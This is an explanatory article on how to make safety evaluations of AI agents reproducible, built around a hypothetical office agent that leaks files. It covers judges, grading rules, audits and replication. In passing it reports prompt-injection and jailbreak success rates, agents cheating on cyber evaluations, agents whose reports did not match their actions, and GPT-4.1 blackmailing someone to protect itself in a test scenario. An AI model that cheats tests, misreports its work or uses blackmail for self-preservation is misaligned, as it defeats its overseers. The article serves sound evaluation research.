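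Masters and colleagues also traced how four programs that use SWE-bench would handle a single timeout. The official program counts the task as a failure. Another retries the task and may record a success. The other two leave the task out, so the score covers one fewer task. In a safety test, a failure that scores zero could be mistaken for a safe run, as an empty reply can.

The team chose the repositories to cover different kinds of software, so the audit doesn't show how common the problem is in agent research as a whole. It also examined code rather than papers, so it would miss any failure counts that researchers added to their papers by hand, though hardly anyone will report a number that their software doesn't count.

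### Changing only the rule

The same paper lists 37 discrepancies between reporting rules: 22 concern success rates, nine concern costs or token counts, and six concern timing. Masters and colleagues describe them as cases in which rules can change a result when the evidence is fixed, but they classify only five as treating the same output, request or run in two ways. Another 13 compare separate runs or reports of the same model and workload, 12 involve one name for two different measures, and seven are contrasts within a single program.

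One of the five, the 15.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified between the coding agents SWE-agent and Agentless, doesn't really fit. Both agents used GPT-4o but wrote different patches, so most of the gap has nothing to do with the scoring. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 problems, and Agentless submitted nothing for four. The gap is 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and 13.3 if they are left out, so the choice of rule accounts for only 2.3 points.

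A second experiment provides better evidence. Masters and colleagues took archived outputs from several benchmarks and scored them again under different rules:

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | How the software runs the test and extracts the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the software runs the test and extracts the answer | 1.0 |
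| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Comparing the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 |

The last result is the largest but the least surprising, because it compares two different achievements. The agents' contest entries passed 34.2 per cent of the time if they had to beat the median competitor and 13.3 per cent if they had to win a gold medal. This is a problem only when an article reports a "pass rate" without saying which one it means.

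The change on τ-bench is more worrying because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent did its job. A grader that compares tool calls with a reference solution can fail an agent that reached the correct database state through different calls. Switching between the two rules reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a buyer who chose between them using one published score would have been relying on the programmer's choice of grading rule.

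### Saving a language model's verdicts

Anyone with the traces can rerun a grader written in ordinary code. But code can't easily decide whether a paragraph about prices gives away a confidential offer, so testers often give such questions to a language model. They need to save the model's verdicts, and the script that builds the table should read them instead of calling the model.

If the script asked the judge again, it might get different answers, because random draws, batching and provider updates affect the judge just as they affect the agent. The provider may also retire the judge. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on traces from a simulated support desk and found that the share of faults one judge detected changed with the engine that ran it.

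Replacing the judge can change the results much more. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested language models on finding the mistake in traces of failed runs. The GPT-6 judges answered "no mistake" for only one of 47 traces, while GPT-5.5 did so for 11. The GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Two human annotators gave exactly the same answer for only 15 of 30 traces, so comparing the judges with people wouldn't settle every case. Judges would probably agree more often about leaked files, which are easier to notice than the mistake in a failed run.

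Four graders disagreed on 274 of 5,064 saved BrowseComp answers, or about 5 per cent. A similar rate in the office experiment would affect 43 of the 800 runs, more than the number of leaks under v2.

For each verdict, the testers should save the exact text the judge received, its full reply, the verdict the script extracted, the model's name and settings, and the date. They need the full reply because the extraction can go wrong. Masters and colleagues found that OpenAI's Evals software assigned the lowest available score when it couldn't interpret a verdict. A leak test that scores leaks as 1 and everything else as 0 would then count an unreadable reply as a safe run. It is better to record the verdict as unknown and count it separately.

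Testers can measure how reliable the judge is by sending it a random sample of traces a second time, storing the new verdicts in another column, and reporting how many changed. They shouldn't replace the first verdicts with the second ones, because they could then rerun the judge until the table showed the results they wanted.

### Reading the transcript or checking the final state

A grader's verdict also depends on whether it reads the transcript (the agent's messages and tool calls) or inspects the final state, such as the files and sent mail after the run.

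A grader that reads only the agent's messages can miss forbidden tool calls. In the GAP records, about a fifth of the responses whose text counted as safe came with such calls, yet none of those texts contained forbidden content. The released file labels text and tool calls separately, so Masters and colleagues only had to compare two columns. They present this as a new analysis, although Cartagena and Teixeira, who created GAP, subtitled their own paper *Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents*. The release doesn't include the full environment behind the calls, so readers can't tell from it what effect they had.

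No improvement to the judge could solve this problem. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives the reason in formal terms. Let $\tau_0$ be a clean trace, let $\tau$ be the same trace with a planted fault, and let $V$ be the part that the judge sees. If

$$V(\tau) = V(\tau_0)$$

the judge receives the same input both times, so on average it raises the alarm equally often for the faulty trace and the clean one.

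Tool calls may not be enough either. *REDAgentBench* (2026) is a benchmark with 1,661 attack cases in simulated workspaces, email accounts, browsers, banks and external files. According to a summary on a programming blog, it tested six models in three harnesses, and the attacks succeeded 65.69 per cent of the time on average. Success rates were 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points lower when judged from transcripts than when judged from the state of the environment. If these gaps apply to the average rate, judging from transcripts undercounted successful attacks by 12 to 18 per cent.

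The blog's figures also show why tables need denominators. For one model, it lists 1,001 harmful runs in the OpenClaw harness and 1,014 in Codex, both out of 1,661 cases, and gives the rates as 66.6 and 61.1 per cent. But 1,001 of 1,661 is only 60.3 per cent, and a rate of 66.6 would require about 1,500 cases. Perhaps somebody copied a number wrongly, or about 160 runs are missing. OpenClaw is slightly safer than Codex if only the rate is wrong, but clearly less safe if runs are missing. A table with one row per planned run would show which explanation is right.

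An agent's text can also make it look more dangerous than it is, for example when it agrees to forward a file but never does. For *SafeClawBench* (2026), human reviewers judged that 147 of 240 results from attacks on agents met the attacker's goal based on what the text meant, but only 63 came with evidence of harm.

Automated judges can miss such differences. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, tested three agents for data leakage in scenarios much like the office experiment. None of the agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Human reviewers found agents whose claims didn't match their actions, and they also found gaps in how the automated judges interpreted the runs.

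Testers also have to decide whether an attempted attack counts as a success. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if evidence confirms its effect. The choice matters for policy v2 because when the approver stops an email with a private contract attached, the agent has tried to send the file but it never leaves the company. From the same traces, testers can get both the number of leaks, which measures how well the whole system works, and the number of attempts, which shows how much depends on the approver. If the agent makes 48 attempts under both policies and the approver stops 16 of them under v2, the entire improvement comes from the approver.

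### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Setia and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They used the same judge model and the same definitions of harm throughout. One version of the judge read the transcript and the agent's final message. Another couldn't see either but had tools for inspecting the environment. The runs came from three existing test environments and included 127 confirmed harms on which both versions gave a verdict:

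| | Transcript judge found it | Transcript judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| State judge found it | 66 | 33 |
| State judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

The transcript judge found 60 per cent of the harms and the state judge found 78 per cent. Counting a run as harmful if either judge reported harm raised the figure to 86 per cent.

Some harms look like routine work in a transcript. In a hypothetical example from Setia and colleagues, an agent sends a presentation to an internal mailing list, as requested. One member of the list is outside the company, but the transcript doesn't show who is on the list. Other harms leave no evidence in the environment. In most of the ten cases that only the transcript judge found, the harm was the act of obeying an instruction.

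The state judge also couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. The office testers could avoid this by giving the judge the frozen starting state for comparison.

Running separate transcript and state judges and saving both verdicts looks better than giving one judge both kinds of evidence. When Setia and colleagues tried a combined judge, it missed more harms than the state judge alone. In one environment, it made about half as many tool calls, perhaps because the answer already seemed clear from the transcript. Saving both verdicts also lets readers choose how to combine them.

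The agent's own account may also influence a judge. In a small test, researchers kept the agent's harmful command and its effect the same but varied how the task was framed and what the agent had to report. When they added a statement that the action was authorised, the transcript judge found one of six harms, down from four. The state judge found all six every time. With so few runs, the drop could be due to chance.

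The 86 per cent figure leaves out runs on which either judge gave no verdict, and in the browser environment both judges gave one on only 49 of 75 runs. Combining the judges also produces more false alarms. OS-Harm is the only one of the three environments with a full set of harmless runs labelled by people. Of those 86 runs, the transcript judge wrongly reported harm in six and the state judge in 14, so counting a run as harmful when either judge reports harm would produce between 14 and 20 false alarms. However, some of the state judge's false alarms may have been real harms that the human annotators couldn't see because they worked from the transcripts.

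False alarms have a large effect when unsafe actions are rare. If the true rate is $p$, the judge detects a share $s$ of unsafe runs, and it raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of safe ones, the measured rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both arms, the measured difference between the policies is

$$q_1 - q_2 = (s-f)(p_1-p_2)$$

On OS-Harm, the state judge had an $s$ of 0.64 and an $f$ of 0.16, so true office rates of 12 and 8 per cent would be measured as 22 and 20 per cent. Both measured rates would be far too high, and the measured improvement would be about half the true one. Code that looks for the contents of known private files should produce far fewer false alarms, so the testers should use it wherever they can and use a model only for the remaining cases.

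Checking the final state works only if the environment carries out the agent's actions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that in MedAgentBench, a test with simulated health records, requests to read data reach the records, but the harness only checks the format of requests to change them and then tells the agent that they succeeded. A grader that looked at the records afterwards would find no change, even if the agent had ordered a dangerous prescription. The office testers would discover such a fault when they plant a leak to check the grader. Graders can also alter the final state themselves, so the testers save it before grading.

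### What a rollout card contains

Readers can try out other rules and graders only if the original records survive. Masters and colleagues therefore propose publishing agent results with a *rollout card*, a set of files that has four main parts:

- The record of the runs includes the tasks, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the files it produced, the timing, and every failure or cancellation.
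- A registry lists each reporting rule with its version and its "view", meaning the part of the record that the rule reads.
- A "drops manifest" for each published number lists the fields and rows the rule used, the runs it excluded, and the distinctions it ignored.
- A statement about the release explains what the publishers have withheld and why.

The drops manifest would show that the rule behind the office agent's 8 per cent rate counted 50 crashed runs as safe. A reader could then apply the other two rules to the same record.

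The team built the format into ERGON, an open-source system for reinforcement learning. Its scoring scripts read the record through a component that logs every field and row they access, so the software can list which fields and rows a rule didn't use. It can't always determine what that omission means. For example, someone who writes a new rule that ignores the order of events must declare that the result gives no information about timing.

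Masters and colleagues published 21 datasets in this format, 17 of them with traces. They also used old releases to answer new questions. In MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. The researchers suggest that agents in the failed runs wasted effort on coordination. Harder tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents work on them longer and fail more often. The researchers acknowledge that the data don't establish a cause.

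Such reuse is often impossible because most of the public releases the team looked at contained only final outputs. The team's experiments used old data, so they don't show whether researchers who plan for a rollout card from the beginning produce more reliable results. Masters and colleagues state that researchers who use a card can still choose a flattering measure or publish only some of their experiments, and must still protect private data.

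### Traces that can't be public

A trace may contain customers' emails, an attack that still works, or instructions for making something dangerous. The simplest way to protect privacy is to use invented data. The office contracts are fictitious, so the testers can publish even the runs in which the agent leaked them. A company that tests an agent on real mail can't do this, and invented contracts don't make a working attack safer to publish.

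Masters and colleagues distinguish several kinds of restricted release, including redacted traces, traces that only approved readers can open, and records with no trace at all. Each one lets outsiders check different things:

| What the testers release | What an outsider can check | What remains uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted traces | The table, and every verdict whose evidence is still there | Verdicts that depend on the missing text |
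| Full traces for approved readers | Verdicts and table, if the reader gets access | Verdicts, for everybody else |
| One row per run, with a hash of each trace | The arithmetic, the missing runs and the effect of other reporting rules | Whether the verdicts are right |
| Hashes only | Whether a trace disclosed later is the original | Every number in the table |

Redaction should keep as much evidence as possible. If the testers replace each private file with its own label, such as "private file 12", a reader can still see that the agent opened that file and attached it to an outside email. Blacking out everything would also hide the leak. The redacted copy has a different hash from the original, so the testers should publish both hashes and the redaction script. They can also run the grader on both versions and list any verdicts that differ.

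Under the third option, the company can keep the traces on its own computers and publish the rows and totals. This protects privacy well and still lets readers answer many questions. For example, anyone can use the 800 rows to compare the three ways of counting crashes without seeing any emails.

Hashes also let a company show that something happened without revealing its content. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes software that records each step of an agent's run with a hash of its result. If the software blocks an action, it stores a record of the refusal with a hash of the blocked content. It can also send the type, time and outcome of each step to a monitoring system without sending the content. An auditor could then see that the office agent tried to send something at 10.42 and that the software stopped it.

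Syed and Silaghi tested the software by altering records in 1,470 ways. It detected every change and flagged none of 120 unaltered records. As with the ledger, someone outside the company has to keep a copy of the final hash. Outsiders could also discover a short secret by hashing their guesses. Adding a long random string to the secret before hashing it prevents this, as long as the string stays private.

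Hashes are much more useful if an auditor can open some of the traces. The company first publishes one row and one hash per run. The auditor then picks runs at random, receives those traces in confidence, checks them against the hashes and grades them again. The company can't prepare a clean sample because it doesn't know which runs the auditor will choose, and if it alters a trace afterwards, the trace will no longer match the published hash.

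If 40 of the 800 verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 40 runs has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the company has hidden only ten leaks, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, and the auditor would need to read about 200 traces to raise it to 95 per cent. The auditor can do better with the same effort by concentrating on runs where the agent emailed an outside address, since a file can't leave the company by email in any other run. The published rows would need a column marking those runs, and the auditor should read a few traces from unmarked runs to check that the column is right.

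## Does a reproducible result show that an agent is safe?

Suppose an outside team rebuilds the harder office experiment from its manifest and gets the same rates, 12 per cent under v1 and 8 per cent under v2. The team has confirmed that the procedure produces these numbers, but not that it measures leaks correctly (its validity) or that v2 would help in a different office. If the testers left the salary spreadsheet off the list of private files, every rerun with the same list will wrongly count an email with that spreadsheet as safe.

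### Tests that are wrong in the same way every time

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems that Bjarnason and colleagues used to measure noise, had faults that repeated runs could not reveal. It was an attempt to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, and three software engineers had independently checked each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

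In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required one way of writing the solution. For example, one problem asks for support for Python's type hints, and its tests check for a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention. A correct repair that uses another name fails on every run and every computer. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

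The auditors chose problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 per cent of it, far more than the few-point difference between repeated runs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A safety test can go wrong in the same way. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four language models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. An earlier draft reported that Claude Sonnet refused 42 per cent of the time, which would have reflected well on its safety training. A later audit found that all 91 supposed refusals were caused by capacity failures on Anthropic's servers, and none of the four models had refused.

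An agent's success can also be misleading if it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Twenty seeds in one office

Even with a perfect grader, the office experiment covers only one world, meaning one complete simulated office with its own staff, files and habits. The approval rule might prevent many leaks in a company that deals with hundreds of suppliers but hardly any in one that rarely writes to outsiders.

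Suppose the testers run all 400 tasks under both policies with one seed and calculate v2's improvement in percentage points. They can repeat this with other seeds and in other worlds. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true improvement between worlds and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds within a world. With $W$ worlds and $K$ seeds in each, the standard error of the average improvement, as an estimate for offices in general, is

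$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2}{WK}}$$

Let $\tau$ be 4 points and $\sigma$ be 3. The testers can afford 20 repetitions. If they run 20 seeds in one world, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{1}+\frac{9}{20}} = 4.1$$

and if they run two seeds in each of ten worlds, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{10}+\frac{9}{20}} = 1.4$$

The second plan is almost three times as precise for the same number of runs. Adding seeds hardly helps the first plan, because its standard error can't fall below 4 points with only one world.

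The testers wouldn't notice this from their data. In a single world they see only the variation between seeds, so they would calculate a standard error of 3/√20, or 0.7 points. If the average improvement is 4 points, their 95 per cent interval runs from 2.6 to 5.4. This interval is correct for that office, but for offices in general it should run from about −4 to 12. The testers can't calculate the wider interval because one world can't show how much worlds differ. With ten worlds, they can use the ten averages as their data and get an interval of roughly 0.8 to 7.2.

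Building a new office costs more than choosing a new seed. If a new world costs $c$ times as much as one repetition, the best number of seeds per world for a fixed budget is

$$K = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{c}$$

Two seeds per office is about right here if creating a new office takes as much work as seven repetitions. If a program can generate offices with almost no work, the testers should use each office only once. Running 20 offices with one seed each would lower the standard error to 1.1 points.

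### What to fix and what to vary

The testers can make a general claim and still use frozen starting states if they freeze ten different offices, hash each one, and run both policies in all of them. The two runs in each office then have the same setup except for the approval rule.

| Factor | To learn what the rule does in this office | To claim that it works more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | The only difference between the arms | The only difference between the arms |
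| Office and tasks | One frozen set | Many frozen sets, each used in both arms |
| Seeds | Several, shared by both arms | One or a few per office, shared by both arms |
| Model, harness and provider | One of each | Each one that the claim covers, with separate results |
| Token and time limits | One setting | Several settings |
| Grader and reporting rule | One | One, checked against planted leaks in every office |

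Results for each model and harness need to be kept separate because changing either can shift scores by many points, and because the models and harnesses aren't chosen at random. An average over three models that happened to be available is weak evidence about a fourth. The test offices should also resemble the companies that will use the agent. Ten offices generated by one program may all be too tidy in the same way.

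MC-EvoBench, the Minecraft benchmark that tests whether agents learn from experience, illustrates the narrower choice. To compare relevant and irrelevant experience, Song and colleagues used a single world seed, 31, with five seeds for the agent. They reset the world and emptied the inventory before each test, so a tool left over from practice couldn't be mistaken for a new skill. This design suits a question about cause, but it can't show how the effect would vary across Minecraft worlds.

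Five agent seeds were too few even for that one world. The small gain that depended on a single seed was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from −0.72 to 0.82. Song and colleagues limit their conclusion to the agents, tasks, seeds and budgets they tested, and say the results don't establish that the agents are safe or capable in real settings.

In a separate part of the study, even the best agent configurations made planks in only 20 to 23 of 42 attempts that included collecting wood, and a crafting table in at most two. The agents never got far enough to use most of the later skills, so Song and colleagues couldn't judge them. Safety tests can have the same problem. An office agent that can't find the right folder won't leak anything from it. Testers should report how many runs reached a point where a leak was possible, so that readers don't mistake incompetence for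 caution.

### When the mix of tasks produces the finding

A benchmark's mix of tasks can also produce a result that looks like a finding about agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied how hostile instructions reach an agent when an attack succeeds, using ActBench, a public collection of 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and an attack version. The hostile text came in a simulated online service's response in some tasks, and in a local file, the agent's memory or a tool's description in others.

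Attacks succeeded in 57.9 per cent of runs with service responses and 56.5 per cent of the others, calculated from the published counts. Service responses carried 84.9 per cent of the 9,199 successful attacks, but that share alone does not show that a security team should concentrate on them. Of the 266 task pairs that the researchers could classify, 225 (84.6 per cent) used service responses, and every pair had the same number of attack runs. Service responses would therefore have accounted for about 85 per cent of the successes even if the route made no difference.

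After adjusting for the type of harm and the method of attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. Rerunning all 24,000 attempts would probably give a figure near 85 per cent, because the mix of tasks would be the same.

They also tried comparing only the runs in which they could find where the agent first saw the hostile text. In these runs, 58.5 per cent of the service attacks succeeded, against 65.8 per cent of attacks by other routes. But they could locate the text in 97 per cent of service runs and only 69 per cent of the rest, so the two groups weren't comparable. They had set a minimum of 70 per cent for each group before looking at the outcomes, so they declared the whole measurement unusable.

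The office results need the same check. If 340 of the 400 tasks involve suppliers, most leaks will go to suppliers. The leak rate for each type of recipient is more useful than each type's share of the leaks, and readers can calculate that rate from a table with one row per run.

### A budget that stops the agent too early

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use. A fixed limit makes runs comparable, but it may also stop an agent before it has done all it can. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. In their main experiment, six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The software summarised earlier work when the text grew too long, and the models could submit new answers after a first attempt. In half the runs, the models were told whether an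 answer was right.

The table shows the average gain from raising the usual limit to the one in the study:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
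| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual limit was adequate for some tests but much too low for others. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a limit that was adequate for an older model may hide more of what a newer one can do.

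The effect was large in cybersecurity, where underestimating a model's ability could be dangerous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens.

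Besides raising the token limit, engineers can get more out of a model by adapting the agent to the task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show how much better the agent would do with such changes. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness, so they describe their results as a lower bound.

They measured capability and not unsafe conduct, and the two may respond differently. With more tokens, the office agent could send more emails and so leak more files, or it could check its attachments more carefully. Testers can find out by running some of the tasks with a generous limit and recording when each leak happens. If $t_i$ is the number of tokens that run $i$ had used at its first leak, the share of $N$ runs that leak within a budget of $t$ tokens is

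$$L(t) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } t_i \le t}{N}$$

Runs without a leak are never added to the count. One set of long runs gives the leak rate for every smaller budget, as long as the agent doesn't know its limit and adjust its behaviour to it. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves in the same way, giving a run credit once any of its answers is correct. A model therefore keeps the credit even if it later abandons a correct answer, and their scores on most benchmarks were lower when they counted only the first or last answer. The rule is right for leaks because a leak can't be undone.

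The curve also shows whether the limit was high enough. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half of it and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens:

$$g = \frac{L(t_{\max})-L(t_{\max}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

They call growth weak if $g$ is below 1 point. On a set of 71 cyber tasks, $g$ was still above 1 point for all ten models at 50 million tokens. If the office agent has leaked in 7.4 per cent of runs by half the limit and in 8 per cent by the end, $g$ is about 2 points. The 8 per cent would then depend on the limit as much as on the agent, so the testers should raise the limit or state it beside the rate.

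### Tuning an agent to a frozen test

Developers can tailor an agent to a test that never changes. Suppose the office developers study the 32 leaks under v2 and find that most involved a folder called Contracts. They forbid the agent from attaching anything in that folder, and the leak rate falls to 2 per cent. Anyone can reproduce that result, but the new rule doesn't protect a company that keeps its contracts in a folder called Legal.

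Developers can tune a model to a test without intending to, because public test material ends up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified, and each could recall details of some problems or their solutions. Given only one problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem's description and solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its reasoning about one of these problems, the model referred to a setting that the description did not require but that appeared in a later version of the software.

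These are reasons not to rely on a single public test, but they aren't reasons to stop freezing tests. The office testers could write two frozen sets of tasks, show the developers one, and keep the other sealed until v2 is finished. They would publish the sealed set's hash beforehand so that nobody could swap the set unnoticed. If v2 leaks in 2 per cent of the open tasks and 8 per cent of the sealed ones, the developers have fitted it to the open set.

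*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of prompts that try to make models ignore their safety rules, similarly uses one set of prompts to choose the strongest version of each attack and a different set to produce the results. It also withholds operational details that could help someone copy the attacks or game the benchmark.

However, secrecy makes outside checking harder. To allow it, an independent auditor could hold the sealed tasks, or the testers could publish them after retiring the set. A sealed set also becomes less useful with repeated use, because a developer who submits 50 versions of a policy and sees each score can tune the policy to the set without reading any of the tasks. The testers therefore have to limit submissions.

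They could instead replace the offices every few months, freeze each new group, and release the old ones. Fresh offices are harder to memorise, but they may differ in difficulty from the old ones. If v2 leaked in 8 per cent of runs in spring and v3 leaks in 5 per cent of runs in new offices in autumn, the change of offices may explain the drop, so the testers need to run v2 in the new offices as well. They should also have people outside the team write some of the offices, because the same authors are likely to overlook the same things each time.

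### What happened when other teams tried

The strongest protection against one team's mistakes is for another team to try to get the same result, and recent attempts have had mixed outcomes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the largest of them, found support for most of the multi-agent incidents it tested but almost none of the prompt injections. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* couldn't always reproduce published success rates for jailbreaks, even though it looked for the most effective version of each attack. It suggests that the models in the original papers may have been easier to fool than newer ones.

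Recent papers had reported success rates of 42 to 98 per cent for attacks on agents that operate a web browser. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded, which puts the true rate below about 2.6 per cent for attacks of that kind. According to Saban, the published figures come mainly from retired models and from the most vulnerable model in each paper, and much of the attacks' success depended on text that the attackers had optimised by reinforcement learning. Other teams can't repeat these attacks exactly if the papers don't release that text.

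Saban didn't have the same text, so the zero isn't evidence that the old attacks have stopped working. It also doesn't show that the models are safe elsewhere. On a coding benchmark, handwritten attacks hidden in skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads) succeeded against the same models up to 100 per cent of the time. Saban attributes the difference to developers training their models against browser attacks in particular. That fits the results, but an outsider can't see how the companies trained the models. A customer who had read only the browser result would have been badly misled about a coding agent, however reproducible that result was.

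In 2025 Anthropic released a test of whether an agent will blackmail somebody to protect itself, and other researchers have since seen blackmail with it. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 blackmailed the person in 65 per cent of runs when their secret was an affair and 36 per cent when it was bribery. Because changing the secret nearly halved the rate, a single scenario gives a poor estimate of how often the model would use blackmail in general. Telling the model to act in certain roles reduced the rates to 11 and 8 per cent, and the most effective role differed between the two secrets.

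*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario to test a method of making models reason more carefully about ethics. The rerun used the prompt template and tools from Anthropic's release. The researchers decided beforehand that if no model did harm even without the method, they would report that the scenarios couldn't measure its effect. They concluded that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios. Some replies broke off before the model stated its action, and the researchers counted these separately from clear refusals.

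When a rerun gives a lower attack success rate, the model, the attack and the environment have often all changed. A second team can separate their effects by starting with the original model and attack text. If those reproduce the published rate, the team can change only the model, then only the attack. The first step becomes impossible once a provider retires the model, so researchers who publish an attack should also report how well it works on at least one open-weight model, which later teams can still run.
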